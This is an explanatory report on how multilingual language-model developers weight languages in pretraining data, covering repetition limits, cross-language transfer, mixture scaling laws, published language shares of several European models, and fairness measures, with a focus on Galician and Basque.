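In *Mix, Don't Tune*, Jeha, Sedova and colleagues (2026) trained models on 200 million tokens of Arabic, almost exactly the amount of Galician in the six-language corpus. With Arabic alone, larger models reached their lowest loss after fewer passes over the text: 69 passes for a model with 150 million parameters, 27 at 380 million, 21 at 600 million and 7 at 1.43 billion. When they mixed in English, the best mixture let the largest model make about 50 passes over the Arabic.

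These results give a rough ceiling on a language's weight:

largest useful weight = (useful passes × tokens available) / tokens in the run

The table uses 20 passes, the top of Sedova and colleagues' range, and compares the two corpora that Lacunza and colleagues used.

| Language and corpus | Tokens available (billion) | Ceiling, 100-billion-token run | Ceiling, 600-billion-token run |
|---|---|---|---|
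| Galician, OSCAR and Wikipedia | 0.21 | 4.3% | 0.7% |
| Basque, OSCAR and Wikipedia | 0.45 | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Galician, FineWeb2 and Wikipedia | 1.6 | 32% | 5.3% |
| Basque, FineWeb2 and Wikipedia | 3.4 | 68% | 11% |

XDoGE guarantees each language at least 4%, which is just under the Galician ceiling in the shorter run. In the longer run, 4% would mean 113 passes, far more than helped in any of these experiments. With the later corpus, 4% is within the ceiling in both runs. Whether a fixed minimum weight is sensible or wasteful can therefore depend on the length of the run, and a developer who sets one should check how many passes it implies. The ceilings are approximate. They may be too high for a 7-billion-parameter model, because repetition helps larger models less and the largest model in Sedova and colleagues' study has only about a ninth as many parameters. However, the result for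 Arabic mixed with English suggests that a ceiling of 20 passes may be too low for a long run.

The ceiling also depends on how much the displaced text would have helped. Under the *ATLAS* formula, once a model has trained on a text r times, one more token of it is worth e^(−λ(r − 1)) fresh tokens. At λ = 0.1, that is 15% after 20 passes and 2% after 40. If a token of Spanish is worth 10% of a fresh Galician token to the Galician loss, then from the 24th pass onward a developer would help Galician more by adding Spanish. (The 0.1 and the 10% are illustrative.) The formula is simplified in at least one respect, since it puts this point at the same number of passes however long the run, whereas Sedova and colleagues found that the best number grows with the length of the run.

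Repeating text can also cause memorisation. Jeha and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which Hernandez and colleagues repeated part of a model's training text many times. The repetition damaged the model's induction heads, components that continue a pattern from earlier in the same text, and shifted the model's capacity from generalising to memorising. The damage therefore extends beyond the repeated language. Larger models showed this damage after fewer repetitions. There is also the risk, raised by Chung and colleagues, that the model memorises private material.

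Developers can sometimes get more text by filtering less strictly. Sedova and colleagues ranked English web pages by quality and trained models on the best ones, mixed with ordinary pages. After 30 billion tokens of training, the loss was 2.80 when the filter kept only the top 1% (26 million tokens) and 2.33 when it kept roughly the top 10%. Early in training, keeping about the top 5% had worked best, because those pages were better and the model had not yet seen them too many times. A lower confidence cutoff in language identification might help for the same reason, but it would add pages that are not in the language, whereas a looser quality filter adds weaker English pages.

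### How much can other languages supply?

The other terms in the *ATLAS* formula are the text that a language borrows from its neighbours. To measure this borrowing, the team trained one model on the target language alone for 42 billion tokens, and another on an even mixture of the target and a second language. They then counted how many tokens the bilingual model needed to reach the same loss:

transfer score = −(tokens the bilingual model needs − 2 × 42 billion) / 42 billion

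A score of zero means that the bilingual model needed as much text in the target language as the other model, so the second language neither helped nor hurt. The average was −0.23 for pairs that share a script and −0.39 for pairs that do not. Taken at face value, the bilingual model needed about 12% and 20% more text in the target language, respectively, but these conversions are rough because the plotted scores are normalised. Sharing a language family also helped, but sharing a script had a larger effect, which the team attributes to shared vocabulary pieces.

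Some language pairs score well above the average. Spanish, Catalan and Portuguese help one another, as do Swedish and Norwegian. English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of the 30 languages in the main comparison, French for 16 and Spanish for 13. Urdu and Pashto interfered with every other language. Unless two languages share both a family and a script, how much one helps the other does not predict how much it is helped in return. Across all pairs, the correlation between the two directions was −0.11.

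The team measured scores directly only among ten large languages and used a statistical model to estimate the rest from experiments that needed less compute. The ten include Spanish and Portuguese but not Catalan, Basque or Galician.

The negative averages are compatible with the idea that small languages can still benefit from large ones, because the score compares training on a second language with training on fresh text in the target language. English, French, Russian and Chinese all had far more than 42 billion tokens in the corpus, so a model trained on one of them alone rarely or never repeated text. When the text in a language has run out, the alternative to training on a second language is repeating the same text.

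Jeha and colleagues tested that alternative in about 1,000 runs. They compared two remedies for scarce Arabic text, mixing in English and tuning the learning rate and the weight decay, a setting that keeps parameters small to limit overfitting. To measure the gain from mixing, they also trained Arabic-only models on up to 2 billion tokens and asked how much Arabic those models needed to match the mixed one.

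| Model size (parameters) | Loss improvement from mixing | Loss improvement from tuning | Best Arabic share | Equivalent increase in Arabic text, by loss | Equivalent increase, by science questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 380 million | 5.7% | 1.2% | 33% | 2.1 times | 2.0 times |
| 600 million | 8.7% | 0.9% | 14% | 2.6 times | 3.1 times |
| 1.43 billion | 12.9% | 3.1% | 10% | 3.2 times | 8.1 times |

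A model with 150 million parameters gained nothing from mixing. The last column shows accuracy on ARC Easy, a school-level science test that the team translated into Arabic by machine. The Arabic-only models improved only from 29.7% to 31.1% as they grew almost tenfold, and guessing would give about 25%. The team attributes this to the test requiring facts, which are scarce in 200 million tokens of Arabic but plentiful in English text.

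For the largest model, they estimate that mixing and tuning together help as much as training on 13.4 times the Arabic text. That figure is an extrapolation, because their largest Arabic-only corpus was ten times the original. The model trained on that corpus was still slightly better than the mixed one, so a little under ten times is the safer estimate.

The Arabic share in the table falls as the models get larger, and Jeha and colleagues see this as a response to overfitting. But they also trained the larger models for longer, and the shares imply that passes over the Arabic text rose from about 20 to about 50. The falling share therefore doesn't show that larger models need less Arabic text, since a share means little without the length of the run.

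For Galician, a 3.2-fold gain from mixing in other languages would give about 0.7 billion effective tokens. Switching to FineWeb2 gave Lacunza and colleagues 7.5 times as much real Galician text. A multilingual developer can do both, and mixing requires nothing extra because the other languages are already in the training data.

Arabic and English share neither a script nor a family, so a useful partner language need not be a relative. Foroutan and colleagues compared partners that share a script or family with partners that don't. They trained models with 1.1 billion parameters on a group of nine Slavic languages and a group of ten languages written in Cyrillic, and gave the largest share of training to English, Russian or both. English and Russian helped about equally at shares up to half of the training text. At 60% and above, which left little text in the small languages, Russian helped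 slightly more. Combining them gave the lowest loss for both groups. For Galician, this favours keeping both Spanish and English in the mixture, although nobody has tested that.

Another way to borrow from other languages is to start from an existing multilingual model. *ATLAS* compared this with training from scratch on a single language, using 2-billion-parameter models in eight languages. The existing model stayed ahead until training reached 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. The comparison doesn't account for repetition of training text. But even HPLT 3.0 has only about 3 billion tokens of Galician, so a developer working on Galician should almost certainly start from a multilingual model.

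### From language families to single languages

Developers who want to set weights with a scaling law have to decide how to represent transfer. He and colleagues proposed a multilingual law in 2024 that does it by language family. Cao and colleagues call it FamilyLaw:

loss on a family = (base loss) × (combined weight of the languages in the family)^(−g)

Here g is a fitted constant, and the base loss depends on model size and the total number of tokens. The law assumes that text in one language family has no effect on another. In the six-language corpus, a Spanish token and a Galician token would count equally for the Romance family, so the law could not be used to determine Galician's weight. Basque would be the only language in its family and would get no benefit from text in the other languages.

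Cao and colleagues tested the assumption by holding Chinese at 5% of a mixture and varying the amounts of Japanese and Spanish. The Chinese loss fell when Japanese, which shares many written words with Chinese, replaced Spanish. FamilyLaw predicts no change, because neither language is in the same family as Chinese.

Cao and colleagues' own law replaces families with a transfer value for every pair of languages. These values come from the Shapley value, a game theory method for dividing credit among players who work together. A language's credit is how much it reduces the loss when added to a group of other languages, averaged over every possible group. Calculating this exactly for ten languages would require training 1,023 models, so they approximate it from the gradients in a single small run, much as DoGE scores its sources. The values hardly depend on model size. Those from models with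 50 million and 243 million parameters had a correlation of 0.999, or 0.989 when each language's effect on itself is excluded.

This law produced the only learned mixture that beat uniform weights in the test of ten languages. A second version of the test divided each language's loss by the loss of a model trained on that language alone, to keep hard-to-predict languages from dominating the total. The ranking at the top was the same, with totals of 11.813 for ShapleyLaw, 11.985 for uniform weights and 12.153 for FamilyLaw. But in the winning mixture, English fell from 26.0% to 18.1%, while Finnish rose from 5.3% to 10.3% and Malay from 1.5% to 2.6%. How a developer adds up the losses therefore matters about as much as the choice of law.

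A law can predict losses well and still lead to a poor mixture. On mixtures it had not been fitted to, the *ATLAS* law explained 82% of the variation in loss, against 70% for He and colleagues' law. Yet the mixture Cao and colleagues derived from the *ATLAS* law did worse than uniform weights in both versions of the test. One likely reason is that a search for the best mixture ends up at extreme weights, where the law was fitted to few or no training runs.

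Neither law determines what weight a language as small as Galician should get. Cao and colleagues limit each language's weight to the text it has, so no text is repeated. In a 100-billion-token run on the original corpus, this would cap Galician at 0.2%. They also exclude from their fits random mixtures in which a language fell to the unstable level of 1.5 billion tokens or less. They note that FineWeb-scale corpora have about that much text in languages such as Basque. In the original six-language corpus, Basque and Galician both have far less.

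### The curse of multilinguality

Conneau and colleagues gave the name "curse of multilinguality" to the finding that a model of fixed size gets worse at each of its languages as developers add more. *ATLAS* measures the curse by adding the number of languages, K, to its law:

loss = L + A × K^0.11 / N^a + B × K^(−0.04) / D^b

Here L is the loss that remains whatever the size of the model, and D is the number of tokens in the target language. The positive exponent means that more languages use up more of the model's capacity. The small negative exponent means that each language then needs slightly less text, because of transfer between languages. Going from 4 languages to 50 raises the capacity term by 32% and lowers the data term by 10%. To serve four times as many languages at the same quality, a developer would need a model 1.4 times as large and 2.74 times as many tokens in total, which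 is 32% fewer tokens per language.

Foroutan and colleagues found no significant curse of multilinguality. When languages kept their natural shares of the training data, English loss was the same with 400 other languages as with 25. They conclude that performance drops come from limited model capacity and noisy text, not from the number of languages.

The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the experiments added languages in different ways. The *ATLAS* runs gave every language an equal weight, so the fiftieth language got as much training as the first. When Foroutan and colleagues went from 200 languages to 400 under the natural distribution, the new languages received only about 10 million of the 60 billion tokens outside English. A flat loss after such a small change is weak evidence about how much learning 200 more languages would hurt a model's performance. *ATLAS* doesn't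 account for repetition in this calculation, although its 50 languages include Yoruba and Samoan, so some of the harm it attributes to the number of languages may come from repeated text.

Another experiment by Foroutan and colleagues bears more directly on how much text a language needs. They trained models with 1.1 and 3 billion parameters on 30 languages and varied the share of English. In runs fixed at 100 billion tokens, the loss on the other languages was stable until English reached about 40%, then rose. When they instead kept 90 billion tokens for the other languages and added English on top, results in those languages did not worsen, even when their share fell to 40% of a 225-billion-token run.

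### Why two teams disagree about flattening the mixture

Foroutan and colleagues' case against flatter weights rests on their runs with a fixed share of English, in which τ = 3.3 cost English several points on benchmarks and raised the loss on other languages. Chung and colleagues had reached the opposite verdict with UniMax, whose nearly equal weights beat the natural distribution at every model size. The two experiments differ in almost every respect:

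| | Foroutan and colleagues | Chung and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Languages besides English | 25 to 400 | about 100 |
| Weight of English | 40% in every run | 47.7% (natural) or about 1% (UniMax) |
| Text | FineWeb2, with lenient cutoffs for many small languages | mC4 after a strict cutoff |
| Length of run | 100 billion tokens | roughly 125 billion tokens |
| Model | Predicts the next token, tested as pretrained | Fills gaps in a text, fine-tuned before testing |
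| Main test | English benchmarks, and loss on the larger languages | Questions in nine languages, averaged equally |

The runs were similar in length, so length probably explains little of the difference. The text matters more: Foroutan and colleagues blame noisy pages from very small languages, and Chung and colleagues' strict cutoff had probably already removed many such pages. The token counts support this explanation but also suggest that repetition played a part. At τ = 3.3, the 200 smallest of the 400 languages received about 7.6 billion tokens, an average of 38 million each. Few languages that small have even 10,000 documents in FineWeb2. Supplying 38 million tokens in a single pass would require 10,000 documents averaging nearly 4,000 tokens each, so training probably read many documents several times. The runs cannot separate the effect of noise from that of repetition.

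Fine-tuning on every test language may also have narrowed the differences between Chung and colleagues' models, whereas Foroutan and colleagues did not fine-tune theirs this way.

Most of the disagreement probably comes from differences in what each team measured. Foroutan and colleagues' benchmark scores are for English alone. The flatter weights reduced the text from the large languages that help English, with the 25 largest receiving 22 billion tokens at τ = 3.3 instead of 55 billion under natural shares. Their losses for other languages are weighted averages over the 25, 50, 100 or 200 largest. They report none for the 200 smallest, which gained the most under the flatter weights, so their results cannot show whether those languages benefited. Chung and colleagues averaged nine languages equally, including Bengali and Swahili, which favours a method that moves text toward smaller languages.

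The teams' results also agree more than their conclusions suggest. The flatter distribution that did badly for Foroutan and colleagues, τ = 3.3, also did worse than UniMax in Chung and colleagues' tests. Foroutan and colleagues did not test UniMax or any other rule that limits how often text is repeated.

The ten-language comparison by Cao and colleagues removes two of the complications, since no language's text had to repeat and the models were not fine-tuned. The better weighting still depended on the measure, since flatter weights gave lower total loss but the English-heavy natural mixtures scored higher on HellaSwag.

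## How do developers of current models divide training text among languages?

Developers who publish their language mix mostly start from each language's natural share of the available text, then adjust the mix by hand. They fix the share of English, double the amount of text in a few favoured languages, or include fewer languages.

The earliest large models were trained almost entirely on English. English made up more than 92% of the training text for OpenAI's GPT-3 and 89.70% for Meta's Llama 2, according to *MEXA* (2024), a study of how English-centred models handle other languages. For Llama 3 (2024), about 8% of the tokens were in other languages. European teams have moved further from English. The developers of Teuken-7B, a model for the 24 official languages of the European Union, lowered the weight of English and raised the weight of every other language, according to *Teuken-7B-Base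 & Teuken-7B-Instruct* (2024).

### EuroLLM: a fixed share for English

The EuroLLM models, from a group of European universities and companies, cover the 24 official EU languages and 11 others. Catalan and Galician are among the 11, but Basque is not. Martins, Alves and colleagues (2025), in *EuroLLM-9B*, describe three phases of pretraining:

| Phase | Tokens (billion) | English | Code and mathematics | The other 34 languages |
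|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,600 | 50% | 5% | 45% |
| 2 | 400 | 32.5% | 7% | 60.5% |
| 3 | 40 | 32.5% | 23% | 44.5% |

In the first phase, the developers divided the 45% among the 34 languages according to how much text each had left after filtering. Only English therefore had a fixed share, although it needs one least. An equal split would have given each of the other languages 1.3%. The developers report the actual shares only in a bar chart.

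The second phase gave English much less weight, but it was so short that English still got 48% of the text over the whole run. The other languages got 46.5%, only 1.5 points more than in the first phase. Scores on three benchmarks, averaged over 11 EU languages, improved noticeably during the second phase. Martins and colleagues also switched to better text and began lowering the learning rate at that point, so the new language mix may explain little of the improvement.

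*EuroLLM-22B* (2026) describes a larger successor trained on the same 35 languages and about 4 trillion tokens. It explains how the team sorted web text into three quality tiers and used the best tier last, but it doesn't give each language's share of the pretraining data. It does give shares for the later fine-tuning data, which is 60% English, 20% other languages, and 20% code, mathematics and science.

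### Apertus: natural shares for 1,811 languages

The Swiss model Apertus covers far more languages than the others. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (*Apertus*, 2025) trained it on 15 trillion tokens, about 40% of them non-English, and kept every language at its natural frequency in FineWeb2. Foroutan, whose study of language mixtures favoured the natural distribution, also worked on Apertus.

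Dividing text by natural frequency gives most of the 1,811 languages very little of it. The 40 largest account for 97.6% of FineWeb2's documents, and the other 1,771, including Basque and Galician, share 2.4%. Since FineWeb2 supplied somewhat under 40% of the training text, those 1,771 languages together made up roughly 0.9% of it.

The team also cut the small languages' text. For the 20 largest languages, it used the quality-filtered text from Messmer and colleagues, keeping the best third of the documents and later the best tenth. For the smaller languages, it did no quality filtering and kept a random third, later a random tenth. This preserved the proportions between languages, but it also discarded Galician pages that were no worse than the ones it kept.

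Going by the published token counts, the run made about 1.3 passes over the random third and one pass over the random tenth, if each stage of training sampled its collections in proportion to their size. For Galician, which has about 1.8 billion tokens in FineWeb2, that comes to 1 billion tokens counting repeats, or 0.007% of the run. At least half of the Galician text was never used, though one full pass would have taken only 0.012% of the run. One full pass over the 1,771 small languages would have raised their combined share from about 0.9% to 1.7%.

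FineWeb2's share of the mixture also fell from 41% in the first stage to 33% in the last, as the team added mathematics and code. EuroLLM-9B's share of multilingual text instead rose in its second phase.

Hernández-Cano and colleagues collected extra Swiss material, including text in Romansh, a national language of Switzerland with very little text online. They left it out of pretraining to keep the process "as neutral as possible". But the natural shares of languages in web data are hardly neutral, because they depend on what people publish online and which pages the crawler collects.

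One technique used to train Apertus could make higher weights for small languages less risky. Training skips the loss on about 2% of tokens, always the same ones in a given passage, so the model is never trained to predict every token in it. Hernández-Cano and colleagues report that this largely prevented word-for-word recall, even of texts repeated 128 times in training. There is no evidence that it also stops the rise in held-out loss that comes with too many passes over the same text.

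### Salamandra and ALIA: doubling Spain's languages

For the Salamandra models, the Barcelona Supercomputing Center doubled the text in Spanish, Catalan, Galician and Basque and halved the computer code. The *Salamandra Technical Report* has the most complete disclosure of any model here, listing the number of documents and words in each language and the multiplier applied to it. Dividing each count by its multiplier gives the original count, from which each language's share before the adjustment can be calculated.

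| Language | Share of words before | Share of words after |
|---|---|---|
| English | 43.3% | 41.7% |
| Spanish | 8.6% | 16.6% |
| Catalan | 0.90% | 1.74% |
| Galician | 0.17% | 0.32% |
| Basque | 0.11% | 0.22% |
| Occitan | 0.003% | 0.003% |
| Code | 12.0% | 5.8% |

The four doubled languages gained 9.1 percentage points of the corpus in total, of which Spanish accounted for 8.0. Doubling adds the most text to whichever language already has the most, so Galician and Basque gained far less. The developers did not double Occitan, although they name it among the official languages they wanted to prioritise and doubling it would have taken another 0.003% of the corpus.

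The developers' description of the mixture is inconsistent on one point. According to the text, they halved both English and code, but the table lists English with a multiplier of 1. The 41.7% is the share after sampling in either case. It is unclear how much English the team started with, so the "before" column could be wrong.

A language's share also depends on the unit used to measure it. Galician has 0.32% of the words but 1.0% of the documents, and a developer could truthfully report either figure. Natural shares also reflect oddities in the collections. Hungarian has 3.9% of the words, more than Portuguese or Italian, because its documents average about 7,500 words, compared with about 900 for Portuguese. The developers do not explain this difference.

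The 40-billion-parameter successor, ALIA, follows nearly the same recipe. Barcelona Supercomputing Center's *ALIA-40b Model Card* lists English at 39.31%, Spanish at 16.12%, Catalan at 1.97%, Galician at 0.31% and Basque at 0.24%. In *ALIA, Europe's first public, open and multilingual AI infrastructure*, the center's director, Mateo Valero, says this ensures a 20% representation for the languages of Spain. The shares of these four languages of Spain add up to 18.6%, and Spanish supplies 86% of that. Catalan, Galician and Basque together make up 2.5% of the training text.

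The main run made 1.6 passes over a first version of the corpus and two over a second. With the doubling, the run covered the Galician text about seven times. The developers then trained the base model on another 424 billion tokens, and on 39 billion more to extend its context window. Barcelona Supercomputing Center's *ALIA 40b instruct 2606* reports both additions but does not give the language mix of either.

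The small languages have a much larger share of the fine-tuning data than of the pretraining data. Galician has 56,724 of the 713,619 example conversations, or 7.9%, about 25 times its share of pretraining. But 60% of the Galician conversations are mathematics problems that another model, DeepSeek-V3, translated from an existing collection, so they add little text written by Galician speakers.

### IberianLLM: fewer languages

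Lacunza and colleagues raised the share of Galician by training IberianLLM-7B on nine languages instead of Salamandra's 35, mostly reusing Salamandra's text. They considered Salamandra's doubling of Galician text unnecessary here because the corpus was already centred on Iberian languages. They show the mixture only as a chart, but Salamandra's Galician collection holds 3.6 billion words before doubling, so Galician probably made up a little under 1% of IberianLLM-7B's 542-billion-token corpus, about three times its share in Salamandra.

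IberianLLM gave Galician a larger share of its training text, but Salamandra-7B trained on roughly three times as much Galician. IberianLLM made three passes over its corpus. Salamandra trained on 12.9 trillion tokens, about five passes over its own corpus, and its Galician text was doubled, which made about ten passes over that text. The extra training may be part of the reason Salamandra scored higher on the Galician tasks.

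### The shares side by side

The table gives pretraining shares, with estimates marked. The last column shows the smallest language for which the developers' figures allow a share.

| Model | Date of document | Languages | Rule | English | Galician | Smallest language with a figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salamandra | February 2025 | 35 | natural, four languages doubled | 41.7% | 0.32% | Norwegian Nynorsk, 0.002% |
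| EuroLLM-9B | June 2025 | 35 | English fixed, others natural | 48% | chart only | none |
| Apertus | September 2025 | 1,811 | natural | about 56% (estimate) | about 0.007% (estimate) | Latvian, about 0.07% (estimate) |
| IberianLLM-7B | December 2025 | 9 | natural, with less English text | chart only | under 1% (estimate) | none |
| EuroLLM-22B | February 2026 | 35 | not stated | not stated | not stated | none |
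| ALIA-40b | undated | 35 | natural, four languages doubled | 39.3% | 0.31% | Basque, 0.24% |

Galician's share of the training text varies more than a hundredfold among these models, even though their developers all set out to serve languages beyond English. The Salamandra and ALIA figures are hard to compare with the others because Salamandra's are shares of words and the ALIA card does not give a unit.

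### Models that reveal less

Developers of some widely used open-weight models describe how they divide text among languages but don't publish the exact shares. Google's developers say UniMax, which gives languages equal shares up to a cap on how often text is repeated, inspired their handling of language imbalance in Gemma 3 (2025), but they do not publish the cap or the resulting weights. Alibaba's Qwen3 (2025) covers 119 languages and dialects, but its developers do not publish a share for each. Tilde, a Latvian language-technology company, gave more detail about TildeOpen (2025), a model for 34 European languages. It sampled the languages equally at first, then by their natural shares, then equally again.

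Hernández-Cano and colleagues complain that developers of open-weight models often reveal little about their data beyond the token count. Developers of closed models tend to reveal even less. OpenAI published the English share of GPT-3's training data in 2020, but when it released GPT-4 in 2023, it declined to describe how it had built the training data.

Few developers have published the language breakdown of their training data, so broad claims about current models are hard to verify. Interoperable Europe, a European Commission site about shared digital public services, puts English at about 90% of the training tokens of popular models as of 2026. That is almost exactly Llama 2's figure from 2023, though it may still be right.

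### What an outsider can check

Readers cannot tell from a language's published share alone whether a model's developers guaranteed it a minimum. A Basque share of 0.24%, for example, could be the natural share of a corpus rich in Basque, the result of doubling, as in ALIA, or a minimum the developers set. To tell these apart, readers would need to know the rule the developers used and the amount of Basque text in the corpus.

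Developers rarely release the training data itself. The Salamandra developers describe their pretraining data in detail but have not made it available, according to the model's entry in the European Open Source AI Index. According to the ALIA card, the dataset will not be released, but a summary of its sources and licences is available by e-mail. The Apertus developers, by contrast, released the scripts that rebuild their training data, so anyone with enough storage could count the Basque tokens in each stage. The EuroLLM team released the web text behind its 22B model, so outsiders could count the text available in each language, but not how often training drew on it.

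The tokenizer is usually the only part of a model that outsiders can inspect, and it can mislead them about language weights. Salamandra's developers built its vocabulary from equal amounts of text in each language, then trained the model on a corpus that was 41.7% English and 0.22% Basque. A tokenizer that handles Basque well is therefore not evidence that Basque had a high weight in training. Weights can't be inferred from benchmark scores either, because scores also depend on transfer from other languages and on fine-tuning.

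Regulation adds only a little information. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, using a template the European Commission issued in July 2025. The template asks for the amount of text in broad ranges and a general description of the languages. It does not ask for each language's percentage, the weighting rule or any limit on how often text is repeated, so a provider could comply fully without disclosing how much of its training text is in Basque, for example.

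### Is anyone using a minimum weight?

Of the models described here, only IberianLLM-7B has a documented minimum weight. Its developers applied the minimum only to the proxy models that produced the weights for the extra training, not to the main pretraining run. TildeOpen's equal phases gave each language about 2.9%, which was effectively a minimum, but the natural phase between them had none. Google may have set a minimum for Gemma 3 or its closed models without publishing it.

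Main training runs are long, which is a good reason not to use a minimum as high as XDoGE's in them. IberianLLM's extra training lasted at most about 335 billion tokens and drew on the later corpus, which has 1.6 billion tokens of Galician. A 4% share therefore meant at most about eight passes over the Galician text. In Salamandra-7B's run of 12.9 trillion tokens, a 0.32% share already meant ten passes, and 4% would have meant more than a hundred.

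A developer of a model like Salamandra could still set a much lower minimum. If repeating text helps only up to 20 passes, Galician could have had about 0.6% of the run, twice what it got. But a single minimum for all 35 languages would have to suit the smallest, and for Norwegian Nynorsk, 20 passes are only about 0.009% of the run. A minimum that low would not raise the share of Galician or Basque, and one high enough to help them would repeat the Nynorsk text more than a thousand times.

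## Does a fair share of training text give a minority language fair treatment?

A language's supply of text limits how much weight it can usefully get. How much weight it deserves is a separate question, with at least four defensible answers. Developers can treat every language alike, treat every speaker alike, aim for equal quality in every language, or put the worst-served language first. In a six-language model, treating languages alike gives Basque a sixth of the training text, while treating speakers alike gives it less than a thousandth. Whatever weight the developer chooses, the tokenizer and the loss function can still put a small language at a disadvantage.

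### Equal languages or equal speakers

Chung and colleagues favour nearly equal weights partly for fairness, because such weights come closer to giving every language the same priority. These weights protect the languages that are easiest to lose. Unlike English, Basque has no larger population elsewhere to keep it alive if people in the Basque Country stop using it.

Weighting languages equally doesn't require speaker counts, but it requires a list of languages, and that list is partly arbitrary. The corpus that Chung and colleagues used has 107 entries for 101 languages because it counts Latin-alphabet text in Russian, Chinese, Japanese, Hindi, Greek and Bulgarian separately. If every entry got the same weight, Chinese would get twice as much as Portuguese.

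Chung and colleagues themselves ask whether the language is the right unit. The alternative they suggest comes from Blasi, Anastasopoulos and Neubig (2021), in *Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology Performance across the World's Languages*, who measure how well technology meets the world's demand for it:

utility of language l = score in l / best possible score

demand for l = n_l^s / (sum of n^s over all languages)

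M = sum over all languages of (demand × utility)

n_l is the number of speakers of language l. Demand is proportional to n_l when s = 1 (the demographic view) and equal for all languages when s = 0 (the linguistic view). Values in between are compromises. Blasi and colleagues write the exponent as τ, but it works the opposite way from the temperature in temperature sampling. M is 0 if nobody benefits from the technology and 1 if every language has a perfect version.

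Given speaker counts, the demand terms can also serve as language weights. Instituto Cervantes' *Spanish* (2025), a yearly survey from Spain's public body for promoting the language, counts 519 million native speakers of Spanish, and 636 million speakers in total when it includes 92 million people with limited competence and 25 million learners. *El español supera los 640 millones de usuarios potenciales* (Monreal, 2026) reports that this total passed 640 million in 2026. The other counts in the table are rounded from common estimates. The Galician count dates from 2012, and the Catalan count includes many second-language speakers.

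| Language | Native speakers (million) | Natural share of the corpus | Share of native speakers (s = 1) | Share with second-language speakers of English, Spanish and Portuguese | Compromise (s = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 390 | 61.4% | 33.3% | 62% | 30.9% |
| Spanish | 519 | 26.2% | 44.3% | 26% | 35.6% |
| Portuguese | 250 | 11.6% | 21.3% | 11% | 24.7% |
| Catalan | 10 | 0.7% | 0.9% | 0.4% | 4.9% |
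| Galician | 2.4 | 0.04% | 0.20% | 0.10% | 2.4% |
| Basque | 0.8 | 0.08% | 0.07% | 0.03% | 1.4% |

Weighting by native speakers would do almost nothing for Basque, whose natural share is already slightly above its share of speakers. Galician would get five times as much text, but still only 0.2% of the total. Most of what English loses would go to Spanish and Portuguese.

If second-language speakers are also counted, giving about 1.5 billion people for English and 265 million for Portuguese, the weights for the three large languages are almost identical to the natural distribution. This is partly a coincidence of the corpus. FineWeb has about 50 times as much English as FineWeb2 has Spanish, so natural shares in those datasets would favour English far more. Still, someone who defends natural shares can sometimes appeal to fairness as well.

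The argument for weighting languages by number of speakers is that an improvement in Spanish reaches about 640 times as many people as the same improvement in Basque. Nearly all adult speakers of Basque and Galician also speak Spanish or French, so a good Spanish model partly serves them. The usual reply is that a model that works well only in Spanish gives bilingual people another reason to switch to Spanish. About three-quarters of people in the Basque Country have Spanish as their first language, and under a fifth have Basque. Instituto Cervantes expects urbanisation in Spanish-speaking countries to reduce the use of minority languages and to help Spanish.

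Worldwide, the choice of s determines which languages take priority. Blasi and colleagues ranked languages by how much an improvement would raise M. The demographic view put Mandarin, Hindi and Spanish near the top, although existing technology already served all three fairly well. A balance of the two views favoured widely spoken but neglected languages such as Amharic, Bengali and Yoruba. The linguistic view favoured languages of very small communities, such as Warlpiri in Australia and Itelmen in Russia.

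### Text per person

To see how far training departs from speaker numbers, Chung and colleagues define a representation ratio:

representation ratio = share of the training text / native speakers' share of world population

A ratio of 1 means that a language gets text in proportion to its native speakers. In the mixture that trained Google's mT5, the ratios ranged from about one-seventh to more than 900, leaving aside Latin and Esperanto, which have few or no native speakers. The five most under-represented languages were Chinese, Punjabi, Yoruba, Bengali and Hindi, each with at least 50 million native speakers. European languages tended to have higher ratios than other languages.

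The next table applies the formula to the six languages, using a world population of 8.2 billion and the weights Chung and colleagues list for their refreshed corpus.

| Language | Natural distribution | τ = 3.33 | UniMax, full budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 9.8 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Spanish | 1.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Portuguese | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Catalan | 1.6 | 9.1 | 9.8 |
| Galician | 1.0 | 22 | 6.5 |
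| Basque | 2.2 | 59 | 13 |

By this measure, every rule over-represents Basque, and two of the three rules give Spanish half the weight it should get. Icelandic and Marathi each have about 13 billion characters in this corpus, so any rule based on the amount of text gives them nearly the same weight, although Marathi has more than 80 million speakers and Icelandic fewer than half a million.

The ratio has a weakness as a standard of fairness, because a model needs about as much Basque text to answer one Basque speaker as to answer 800,000. Per-head budgets make sense for clinics or schools, where each person takes up capacity, but a model's quality in Basque depends on the total amount of Basque text, however many people use the model.

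Speakers still matter for deciding how much each improvement is worth, and diminishing returns then favour small languages. Suppose that the loss on each language is proportional to 1/weight^b, with the same constants for every language, and that no language helps another. A developer who wants the lowest loss for the average speaker should then set

weight of l ∝ n_l^(1/(1+b))

With b = 0.26, the exponent *ATLAS* fits for Swahili, the power is 0.79. Basque's weight rises from 0.07% to 0.24% and Galician's from 0.20% to 0.58%. So even a developer who cares only about speakers should give small languages more than a proportional share, though far less than the 4% that XDoGE guarantees. The calculation leaves out repetition and transfer, both of which would change the answer.

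### Equal quality, or help for the worst served

Users see a model's answers but can't see its training mixture, so a developer might aim for equal quality across languages instead of a particular share of text. *Evaluating the Diversity, Equity and Inclusion of NLP Technology* (2022), a study of Indian languages, measures equality with the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. It is 0 when every language has the same score and approaches 1 as the total score concentrates in a single language.

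The TyDi QA scores of Chung and colleagues' 13-billion-parameter models, in nine languages, show what can go wrong.

| Mixture | Lowest score | Highest score | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 79.1 (English) | 86.7 (Indonesian) | 0.016 |
| UniMax | 78.1 (English) | 89.5 (Bengali) | 0.026 |

The natural distribution is more equal by this measure, yet UniMax scored higher in six of the nine languages. If equality is all that is measured, a mixture looks worse for helping a language that already scores well, and a developer could improve the result by making the best languages worse. The average score doesn't have this problem. UniMax's average is higher by 1.1 points when every language counts the same, going by the per-language scores, and by roughly one point when every native speaker does.

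English has the lowest score in both models, although it made up nearly half of the training text in one of them. This is probably because native speakers wrote the questions separately in each language, so the English ones may be harder. Translating one set of questions into every language would make the scores comparable, but Chung and colleagues avoided translated benchmarks for their main tests because translations read unnaturally and carry over the outlook of the English originals.

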